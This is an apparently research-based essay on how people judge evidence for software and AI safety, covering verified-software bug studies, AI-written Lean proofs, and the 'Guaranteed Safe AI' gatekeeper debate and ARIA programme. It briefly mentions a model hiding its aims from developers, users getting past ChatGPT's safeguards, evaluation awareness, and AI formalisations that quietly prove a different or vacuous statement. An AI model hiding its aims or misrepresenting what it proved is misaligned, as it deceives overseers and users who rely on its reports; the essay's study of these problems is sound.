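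Chatbots gain operating experience much faster than aircraft. A service that handles 100 million requests a day reaches three billion in a month. If no failures occur, that is enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion. This only helps with failures that somebody notices and that people can survive. A wrong answer about tax meets both conditions, but a model that hides its aims from its developers fails the first and could fail the second. Developers could still partly follow the aircraft makers' example by keeping the simple components around a model, such as a verified output filter, unchanged when they replace the model.

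### Among the builders of AI

In the 1980s, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe began several years of participant observation in American laboratories that built expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge through hand-written rules. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), she reported that the builders treated knowledge as something they could extract from an expert's head and put into a machine. They paid little attention to what experts knew but couldn't say, or to how much experts' work depended on other people. By her account, the rules could leave out much of what the expert did, so even a program that engineers can check rule by rule could have a large specification gap.

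Samir Passi and Steven Jackson's *Trust in Data Science* (2018) draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team that worked with learned models. The data scientists and their business colleagues negotiated over what a performance figure meant for the business, whether the data was credible, how far a result could depart from intuition, and how well anyone needed to understand the model. The test score was one consideration among several, and people with different jobs had to explain it to one another before they could agree to rely on it. This counts against the idea that machine-learning training teaches people to accept a test score as sufficient, since that habit should have shown in such a team.

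A third project studied research on fairness in machine learning, where computer scientists try to stop systems from treating groups of people unjustly. For *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), Fahimi, Russo and colleagues interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe in 2022, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They didn't observe anyone at work, but several of the team had first-hand knowledge of the setting because they belonged to the same European research project as most of the interviewees.

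An interview study of fairness research uses a concept that the sociologist Joan Fujimura developed in her work on cancer laboratories. A research problem is "doable" when the experiment, the laboratory and the outside world all fit together. In fairness research they often didn't. One professor could have built a bank several models to predict whether borrowers would default, each for a different period, but the bank's budget couldn't cover maintaining them. Other interviewees wanted to try their software on real users but ran out of time before the grant ended. Grants also had to keep junior staff employed, and one professor said that "the projects are just a funding tool".

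All ten had doctorates in computer science, so their answers can't show what difference other training would have made. The answers do suggest that budgets and deadlines, as well as reviewers, shape the evidence researchers publish.

### A second training

People who work on AI safety may also pick up their standards after university. In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues described an "AI safety epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They argued that several overlapping movements had merged to form it, including effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future.

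Ahmed and colleagues examined four sites where the AI safety community recruits people and produces knowledge: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, follow the forums, take a job at an AI company and keep reading safety research on the same forums. They also emphasised the community's funding, especially from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose foundation made large grants in 2022 before his company went bankrupt. They worried that the community's moral convictions were reaching policy-makers as technical advice.

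If this account is right, a logician and a statistician who both spend five years on these forums could end up with similar standards of evidence, accepting forecasts and written arguments as well as proofs and tests. But Ahmed and colleagues described what members share and didn't compare members from different disciplines.

Direct replies from the community were thin. On one of its forums, a reader complained that they couldn't find the main point in the abstract, and the discussion moved on to paragraph length. Safety researchers made more substantial comments to journalists about the same problem, without referring to the study. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, several of them defend working outside academic journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper,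 which is too slow for work on the newest models. Others are more critical. When David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked colleagues outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues, one reason they gave was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which has also given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, so the article is partly the community's criticism of itself. The picture of a field that depends on a few donors may also be going out of date. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data analysis posted on a community forum, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023.

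In the Transformer article, a former OpenAI researcher said that staff there needed much less support for a claim about how good AI was going to be than for a claim about its drawbacks, an imbalance that recalls the Challenger teleconference. Another former employee said that most comments that people outside the research team made on papers were about how the papers would look, not whether they were right. If these former employees' recollections are accurate, how much evidence a researcher at the company needed depended on the conclusion, whatever the researcher's training.

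### Seventy workshops at Google

Between 2019 and 2025, a team at Google ran more than 70 ethics workshops for about 1,000 people, mostly engineers and their colleagues on product and research teams. The workshops lasted a day or two. Participants played users, regulators or attackers in a story about their own product's future, then wrote down what they would do differently. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) draws on notes, interviews and direct observation of ten workshops to identify 24 ways the sessions went wrong.

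Several of these concern what engineers were willing to take seriously. In one workshop, the lead facilitator made a mistake about the architecture of the team's networked system. The engineers exchanged glances, and several withdrew from the discussion. They came back after a second facilitator, who knew the technology better, admitted the error and showed that the ethical point still held. In another workshop, an engineer on a computing infrastructure team objected that "ethics is subjective". The facilitators later learned that earlier company training had seemed abstract and remote from the team's work. Senior engineers were among those most likely to find the role-play silly.

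The engineers seem to have judged the speaker before the argument. That can be sensible, since someone who gets the architecture wrong may be wrong about other things. It could also keep verification and machine learning apart. Engineers might stop listening to a proof specialist who misdescribes how developers train a model before they consider the theorem, and logicians might do the same to a machine-learning engineer who uses "proof" loosely.

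The evidence is limited because all the teams had volunteered and several of the researchers had helped to run the programme they were assessing. The researchers also didn't compare participants by training or formally measure whether the workshops changed any product. They cite a 2014 study by Cech, which found that engineering students' concern for public welfare declined during their professional education. That is an effect of training on what engineers care about, but it doesn't show whether training also affects what they accept as evidence.

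### Inside an alignment team

None of this fieldwork took place in the alignment team of a frontier laboratory (a company that builds the most capable models), and none of it compared colleagues with different training. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because people in those teams help decide what counts as enough evidence that a system is safe. METR has spent months inside Anthropic, but not to make this comparison. The nearest attempt may be a second project by Ahmed and her colleagues, on the work practices of people in alignment, which Princeton CITP announced as research in progress.

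A fieldworker could sit in on the meetings where a team decides whether a result is convincing, provided the company agreed to let the findings be published. The fieldworker would record who asked for another test, who asked for a definition or a proof, and who wanted to know how the result would look outside the company. By also noting each person's doctoral subject and present job, the fieldworker could see whether former verification researchers still ask different questions after a year or two, and whether their questions ever delay a release.

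## Measured results: errors found in verified software, and proofs written by AI

How far an engineer should trust a proof depends partly on how verified software has performed when people tried to break it. In the 2010s, two groups of researchers tested verified programs with the methods they would have used on any other software, and counted the bugs they found.

### Random programs for a compiler

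Compiler bugs are hard to spot, because programmers whose software misbehaves usually suspect their own code. Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr, of the University of Utah, looked for them with Csmith, a tool that generates random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one version printed a different number from the rest, its compiler had probably made a mistake. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), they reported more than 325 new bugs from three years of testing. They found 79 of these in GCC and 202 in LLVM, which together compile much of the world's software.

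The group also spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, a C compiler whose developers had proved that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program. The proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Csmith still found errors in the code CompCert produced. One random program tested whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. CompCert got this wrong because it treated the numbers as unsigned, which turned −1 into 4,294,967,295. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which prepares C code for the rest of the compiler and which the proof didn't cover. Two more came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out the 16-bit limit on a number in one of the processor's instructions.

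CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of the front end. After that, the development version was the only compiler tested that the Utah group could not get to produce wrong code. They never found a bug in its verified optimiser, although they found many in the optimisers of the other compilers. Compiler bugs were common enough to count, unlike the failures Butler and Finelli had in mind, at rates of about one in a billion, when they argued that no experiment could show whether verification makes software safer.

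Distributed systems, in which several computers have to agree on shared data even when messages go missing, had a similar record. Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues reviewed and tested three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and reported 16 bugs in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that ran the proofs. One system sent its messages by a method that can deliver the same packet twice, although its proof assumed that this never happened. In another, the tools could report success after the prover had crashed. The researchers found no mistakes in the protocols, which are the rules by which the computers reach agreement and the part the developers had proved correct.

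So the faults lay in unverified parts and false assumptions, as we would expect from Fetzer's argument about physical machines. Bug counts don't measure how often users would have run into the bugs, but testers can use the counts to decide where to look.

### Two lines a day

Most companies never faced this question, because proof took too much work. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Testing and automatic analysis had already found 16 defects in the code, and the proof work found another 144. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C. That is about two lines of code per person per working day. At that rate, a company with a million lines would have needed 2,300 person-years.

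In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann expected AI to change this. He argued that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up here, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Within a year, AI systems had produced proofs on a scale that no human team had attempted. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean.

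Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated the time saved in formalising another proof, OpenAI's 166-page paper on the equations of fluid flow. He assumed that a page of research takes 20 times as much work to formalise as a page of a textbook, which gives 132,800 person-hours for the whole paper. OpenAI needed 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and 17 hours of running time isn't the same as 17 hours of labour. But even if Cook's estimate is ten times too high, the time fell several hundredfold.

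Proofs became far easier to obtain within about a year, while machine-learning engineers' training stayed the same. This is close to a natural experiment on why these engineers seldom asked for proofs. If training had taught them to be content with tests, easier access to proofs should have made little difference. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) lists the creator of Claude Code and lead developers of the coding tools Codex and Cursor among the people now talking about formal verification. One of them, Boris Cherny of Anthropic, gave Claude a couple of short prompts to formalise a piece of the company's software and got 16 sets of bug fixes.

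Cost therefore seems to explain at least some of the old reluctance, but the evidence is a few public posts by people whose companies sell AI coding tools. The need for proofs also grew in the same year. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) points out that programmers understand less of their software when AI agents write it, so they need some other assurance that it is correct. And Cherny used the proofs to find bugs in ordinary code, much as a tester would, not to decide whether a learned system was safe.

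### 239 theorems about not crashing

The largest of these projects began with tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project continually "fuzzes" open-source libraries, which means feeding them huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that the company and its partner Theorem had used Claude to turn such tests into proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and that each theorem has this form:

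for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the program run on x exits normally

A normal exit means the program did not crash, fail an assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code) or make a memory-safety error, such as writing outside the memory set aside for the data. Attackers often exploit memory-safety errors. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so any fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of them.

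Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and the core of Rocq checked them. Keles puts their total length at a billion lines, or about four million for each entry point, some twenty times the length of the seL4 proof. While writing the proofs, Claude found and patched bugs that had gone undetected for years. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications of some that Claude could not prove. Some of the theorems are therefore about repaired code, not the versions people had installed, and the 239 are the successes from a longer list.

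The theorems hold within a model of the computer in which each program runs as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V processor under Linux. Most servers use other processors, and a compiler bug could affect the version for one of those without affecting the version in the proof. The theorems also don't rule out other bugs in the libraries, since an image decoder that returned a black square for every file would still satisfy its theorem.

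The proofs are about the compiled program, so within the model they don't rely on the compiler being correct. Csmith had found hundreds of faults in compilers. Other teams have since taken the same approach on more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program on x86, the usual kind of processor in servers and desktop computers.

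In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) worked on the code library of the messaging app Signal, in the form that runs on ARM processors. They proved much more than the absence of crashes, including properties such as authentication and forward secrecy (an attacker who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages). The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. This trusted part is about one 250th the length of the proof, but three times the length of seL4's code.

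Keles favours verifying compiled programs but thinks this solves only a small part of the problem, because the models of the processor and of Linux may also be wrong. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how such a fault got through in 2026. Fuzzing a verified version of the compression program zlib revealed a buffer overflow, a memory error, in the Lean runtime. The proof didn't cover the runtime, which is supporting code that the compiled program needs. Regehr (2026), who helped build Csmith, remarked that this closely resembled his experience with CompCert about 15 years earlier.

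Customers may not know how much of a piece of software its proofs cover. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries by Cryspen, a company known for verified code. Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked it on the code-sharing site GitHub and accused it of bad faith. Cryspen also replied with an essay on the strengths and limits of verification. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the properties they have verified, which would have helped both here and in the similar dispute over VIPER.

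### Proofs of the wrong statement

When proofs took years, the people who wrote them had strong reason to make sure they were proving the right thing. Now that AI can write proofs quickly, that incentive is gone. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from proving to specification and modelling. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with both, but they support the claim with good examples.

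In one test, an AI system had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became a theorem. A specification for a brake controller could fail in the same way if its assumptions described a road that can't exist.

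*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured how often translations into Lean go wrong, using 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. Tolmach and Klaus report that 89.5% of one AI agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the text. For programs, they cite the benchmark SysMoBench. When its developers asked Claude to describe how a particular database program keeps its copies in agreement, it essentially returned the textbook version of the method. The description passed every automatic check but had little to do with the software. Across the leading models, descriptions scored close to 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real code.

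Tests can catch many of these mismatches. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents copied parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. Before trying to prove anything about a copy, the agents compared it with the original on tens of thousands of inputs. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the program or corrupt its memory. Each theorem is proved about the copy, and the evidence that the copy matches CPython comes from testing. If 30,000 inputs produce no mismatch, the rule of three (3/n) limits disagreement to about one input in 10,000, provided that real inputs resemble those tested.

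### Buzzard's checks

Mathematicians had the same problem on a large scale after 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers of new mathematics, 290 of them with Lean code. In the Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explains what to check before believing that such code proves a paper correct.

The first check is whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is false, because zero is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice that, but a mistake would be much harder to spot in the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, which the company Axiom has formalised. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who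 claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 "sporadic" groups, the exceptions that fit no general pattern.

For about 38 of the 290 papers, the Lean code doesn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, a paper on an algebra conjecture open since 1960 came with code for one of its corollaries.

The code also has to compile on somebody else's computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. He also mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let the checker accept an invalid proof. Kleppmann had thought it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker, which now looks a little too confident. Buzzard has no reason to think that any of OpenAI's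 theorems would fail these tests, but he objects that people are relying on the results before anyone has finished testing them.

In his first check, he restates De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's 1979 point that no proof covers the step from an informal requirement to a specification.

Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system proved it, since a wrong list of groups would probably have made the theorem false. Engineers can't reason this way about software, because it is easier to prove that a program meets a specification that requires too little than one that requires enough. A successful proof therefore isn't evidence that the specification is adequate.

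### A correct theorem and a different argument

A formal proof can also establish the right theorem by an argument that differs from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, start with a small example. They wanted to show that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave a chatbot a deliberately wrong proof, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, whereas p(0) is 1. They asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean. It used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who took that as confirmation of the original argument would have been mistaken.

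Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's work showing that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a solution by using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest statement in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it proves slightly less. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean shows the main theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They conclude only that the Lean code does not verify the written proof, which needs the same review as any other paper.

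They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding for every program whether it will ever stop), which no computer can solve. But this result applies to a method that would work for every text, and a careful reader can still compare one paper with its code.

Their complaint is the opposite of De Millo and colleagues', because here the long proof that nobody reads is reliable and the readable version is in doubt.

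A mismatch between two proofs is a serious problem for mathematicians who want to learn from the paper. It matters less for safety, where a mismatch between two statements, as in Buzzard's version of Fermat, would be far more dangerous.

### Belief on authority

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes theorems that Lean has checked, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he borrows the idea that deduction is a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who refuses to be convinced until the argument leaves no alternative. Lean automates the sceptic's role, and Friedman thinks something is lost because people learn by doing the doubting themselves. Somebody who tries to picture a straight line that crosses a circle three times soon sees why it can't, which they would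 not learn from reading that Lean has accepted the theorem. By this standard, Friedman does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them.

De Millo and colleagues held that people could only either believe an unread proof blindly or not believe it at all. Friedman's answer is to believe it without calling that belief knowledge.

A proof checker that anyone can rerun is a better authority than most, even if checking a very large proof takes 96 cores. Mathematicians also accept many long proofs they have never read because colleagues vouch for them. A standard of personal verification counts against testing as much as proof, since an engineer who approves a release on a colleague's test report hasn't personally verified anything either.

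Keles thinks testing has an advantage here because a person can examine and confirm a bug report, whereas a claim that a program is verified depends on definitions, models and tools that are hard to check. He is right about failed tests, but a record of 10,000 passed tests is harder to confirm. A reader has to trust that the cases resembled real use and that nobody left out the failures.

The people raising these objections mostly work with proofs. Buzzard has led a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company. As with VIPER, the specialists were among the strictest judges of what a proof had shown. They now argue about whether the specification is the right one and how much of the trusted base anyone has checked, and rarely about whether proving things about real software is practical.

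### Verified code around a learned model

All of these results concern ordinary code or mathematics, and none proves a large learned model safe. Suppose a team extended the work on the 123 libraries to the software that runs a chatbot. It could then prove that the program exits normally for every prompt smaller than 64 MB. This would be useful, because an attacker could no longer take over the server with a malformed prompt. But the software handles the model's parameters only as numbers in a file, so the theorem would hold whether the chatbot was honest or deceitful.

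Making proofs less laborious would help if labour were the only obstacle, but there is also no specification of honesty to prove a system against. AI systems can draft specifications too, but someone has to be able to tell a good draft from a bad one. Nobody has a reference program for honesty to run a chatbot against, as Andrews and Zhang had when they ran each Lean copy against the real Python to see where the two differed.

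## Published arguments over proof in alignment research, and one funder's decision

It may not be possible to prove that a chatbot is honest, but an engineer can still try to prove things about what an AI system is about to do. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed systems in which an AI's plan takes effect only if a program can first guarantee that the consequences are acceptable. They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system. They point out that OpenAI spent several months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

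The 17 co-authors include verification specialists, physicists and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning. Their paper led to a public argument among people whose backgrounds are mostly documented. A British government agency has put £59 million into the idea.

### A gatekeeper for a small grid

The proposal has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification, provided the world model is right. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of the British programme, Dalrymple (2024) calls this arrangement a "gatekeeper" and suggests electricity grids as an early use.

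Suppose an AI runs the grid on a small island and decides every half-hour how much power, g, to order from the gas plant. In the world model, demand d is between 90 and 100 megawatts, and the wind turbines produce w, between 10 and 30. The specification requires enough power for everyone, with at most 35 megawatts left over, because the island's batteries can't absorb more. The verifier therefore has to establish, for every possible d and w, that

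0 ≤ g + w − d ≤ 35

The worst shortage comes with the least wind and the most demand, which requires g ≥ 90. The worst surplus comes with the most wind and the least demand, which requires g ≤ 95. If the AI orders 92, the gatekeeper lets the order through. If it orders 85 because it forecasts a windy evening, the gatekeeper blocks the order and a simple backup controller orders 92, even if the forecast was right. This check doesn't require inspecting the AI's internals or working out its aims.

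A real grid has far too many parts for anyone to do this by hand. Dalrymple wanted AI models to help experts write the world model, which people would then audit, and other AI models to search for the proof. A verified proof checker would decide whether the proof was valid. His example of a specification compares the AI's behaviour with doing nothing:

P(the AI harms someone who would be unharmed if it did nothing) < 10⁻⁴

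Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed" to cover more than formal proof. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, where people can read and check the proof. They place standardised tests at level 2 and count a guarantee as strong from level 8, where the verifier searches for failures for a limited time and can calculate how much it has left uncovered.

### Modelling the wind and modelling a virus

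Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that proofs apply to systems of symbols and nobody has an adequate symbolic model of the physical world. For example, before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only to about 40%.

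Nora Ammann, one of the 17 co-authors, answered in early 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model only has to be sound, not exact. On the island, "between 10 and 30 megawatts" can be true even if nobody can predict the wind. Such a model also doesn't need the complete atmospheric data that Dickson had thought it would.

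However, a range wide enough to be safe may be too wide to be useful. If demand on the island could be from 80 to 110 megawatts and wind power from 0 to 30, g would have to be at least 110 and at most 85, so the gatekeeper would block every order. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a specialist in software testing, gave the other main critique in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In a comment on Ammann's post, he called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. His objection seems too strong for a grid, whose operators have long records of wind and demand. It is more plausible for problems that depend on how individual people will react, and Ammann also considers the approach less suited to those.

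Dickson also objected that engineers have estimates of how often physical systems fail, not guarantees. Martinez Suñe replied that the proposal doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because the specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. Ammann likewise distinguished a proof that something will never happen from a proof that its probability is below some limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that helps to settle this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that they have proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

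(1 − ε)ⁿ

A year on the island has 17,520 half-hours. If ε is one in a million, the probability of a whole year without a breach is at least 98.3%, but if ε is one in 10,000, the guaranteed minimum is only 17%. The proof doesn't give a value for ε, so somebody has to estimate it. By the rule of three, supporting an estimate of one in a million would take three million half-hours of records, or about 171 years, with wind and demand always within their ranges.

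So Dickson is right that the final figure is an estimate. But it is now an estimate about wind and demand, not about the AI. Evaluation awareness therefore isn't a problem as long as the AI can affect the island only by ordering power. Distribution shift is still a problem, since islanders may use electricity differently once an AI controls the supply.

The argument over DNA was more confused. Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023), an earlier and bolder paper, called mathematical proof "humanity's most powerful tool for controlling AGIs" (artificial general intelligences). One of its examples was a DNA-synthesis machine with a safety proof. Dickson took this to mean predicting whether any given sequence could harm people, which would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds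 said the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Ammann's answer was to check whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell and, if so, to block the sequence. This would also block some useful gene therapies, and she concedes that her wider plan for protection against viruses is too hard for now. In a comment on her post, Omohundro denied that he and Tegmark had proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. He wanted a machine that provably makes only the sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board.

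Omohundro's machine is much more realistic, and resembles the filter that stops a chatbot from printing listed card numbers. But the proof would show only that the machine obeys its list of sequences. Biologists would have to decide which sequences belong on the list, presumably from laboratory evidence.

A customer would also need to know that the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes. Dickson thinks this would take continuous physical inspection. Ammann would use cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, though she accepts that people would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

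### Competing with unverified AI

Hatfield-Dodds's talk began with the objection that large AI models are too big to verify directly. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that a gatekeeper checks what a model proposes to do, not its parameters.

His objection about competition is harder to answer. He broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but doubts that such software can outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. Someone will therefore keep using the unverified systems, and their risks will remain. He also thinks that building AI only as a tool that answers questions would not solve the problem. A user could turn the tool into an agent with a few lines of code that repeatedly ask it for the best next action and carry out the answer.

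Omohundro replied that nobody has to give up machine learning, because a powerful model can do any calculations as long as it delivers a proof with its solution. He would put gatekeepers on the machines and infrastructure that an AI needs to act, so that a tool turned into an agent would still have to get past them. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gives a more speculative answer, conjecturing that the more intelligent a neural network is, the more of its knowledge it will be able to turn into provably safe code.

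Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought its help with models and specifications would come too late. The prediction about proofs has held up well, since AI now writes them in bulk. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, mostly supports Dickson on specifications, because it found the same gap between syntax and meaning seen in the Lean translations of textbook mathematics.

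The same survey found that the only approach in production use is runtime monitoring, which gives guarantees for one step or a few steps at a time. In one study of AI agents that carry out transactions, blocking most unsafe actions didn't reliably result in the agents completing their tasks safely. A gatekeeper that stops an agent halfway through moving money between two accounts may leave the customer worse off than no gatekeeper would.

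Hatfield-Dodds's most telling complaint was that advocates argue for feasibility by discussing closed, well-understood systems such as grids, but argue for importance by saying that near-future AI in general needs rigorous guarantees. Ammann's post does a little of both. She says that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally, but also presents it as a way to contain AI systems too dangerous for people to talk to directly. She responds to the apparent conflict by saying that many narrow applications could together cover a lot of ground.

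How much of AI's work gatekeepers would need to handle depends on the goal. Dalrymple's thesis includes a simple game-theory model in which rival AI developers decide whether to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers. Cooperation becomes stable if the arrangement makes the world safe within 15 years and meanwhile delivers more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. These thresholds depend on the model's assumptions, but they show that he didn't expect gatekeepers to take over most of what AI does.

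### Who took which side

If training decided these positions, specialists in proof would support the proposal and people from testing and machine learning would oppose it.

| Person | Training or earlier work | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Sanjit Seshia | Formal methods | Co-author of the proposal |
| Yoshua Bengio | Neural networks | Co-author |
| Max Tegmark | Physics | Co-author, and of the bolder 2023 paper |
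| Steve Omohundro | Physics | Co-author, and of the bolder 2023 paper |
| David Dalrymple | Software engineering and several sciences | Lead author |
| Nora Ammann | Founded a research group on intelligent behaviour | Co-author, wrote the main reply |
| Zac Hatfield-Dodds | Software testing, including much of a PhD | Critic |
| Andrew Dickson | Writes as an engineer and computer scientist | Critic |

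Seshia fits the prediction, but Bengio supports quantitative guarantees despite having made his career in machine learning, where researchers are supposed to be content with test scores. Christian Szegedy, who was at the AI developer xAI, also signed the paper, so working at a company that builds large models doesn't rule out support either.

Hatfield-Dodds only partly fits this pattern. He maintained Hypothesis, a testing tool with about a million users that generates random inputs and checks whether a stated property holds for them. It can also try to prove the property. He says he likes formal verification and wants it to be one method among several. He attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, but turned down an offer to be a co-author because he didn't believe its core claims. Another commenter, who had done part of a PhD on generating programs automatically from specifications,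 broadly agreed with him.

His training may show more clearly in what would change his mind. He wrote that he would love to see a demonstration project, but that detailed papers and posts don't persuade him. Omohundro starts from the opposite presumption, that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. He blames the 1979 paper by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis for setting computer science back by decades. This roughly fits the popular picture of the two camps, although Omohundro, who wants proof, trained as a physicist.

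Training also seems to affect what kind of guarantee the supporters want. Bengio would use neural networks to estimate how probable many different theories of the world are, with a guarantee that the estimates approach the right answer as computing power grows. Tegmark and Omohundro, the physicists, want world models that engineers can derive from the laws of physics. Seshia would divide a system into parts, work out what each part must guarantee to the others, and write the specification for the system as a whole. These are only four prominent people, and someone looking for such a pattern could probably find one in any group this small.

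The list of co-authors can't show how common support is within each profession, because people sign position papers they already agree with. Skill in proof can also lead to pessimism about guarantees. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses methods like those of the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing to prove that if a system never makes a false claim, and people assume that it never does, there are problems that a person can provably solve and the system can't. The result depends on strict definitions and doesn't rule out a gatekeeper for a grid.

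### ARIA moves £18 million

People risk little by arguing on a forum, so a funding decision may be better evidence of what they believe. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, hired Dalrymple to run a programme on gatekeepers. In ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), he compared the intended level of assurance with that of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The agency committed £59 million over four years.

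Dalrymple's 2024 thesis divided the work into three areas, each meant to refute a sceptics' claim. The first would build a language and tools for models, specifications and proofs, to answer people who say that nobody can specify safety in the real world. The second would fund a single institution, ideally British, to adapt leading AI models to the task and show that verified systems can compete. The third would get an organisation to use a gatekeeper in practice, possibly for grids, supply chains or clinical trials. His highest hope was a worldwide scientific consensus, followed by an agreement to use the most powerful AI only in this way.

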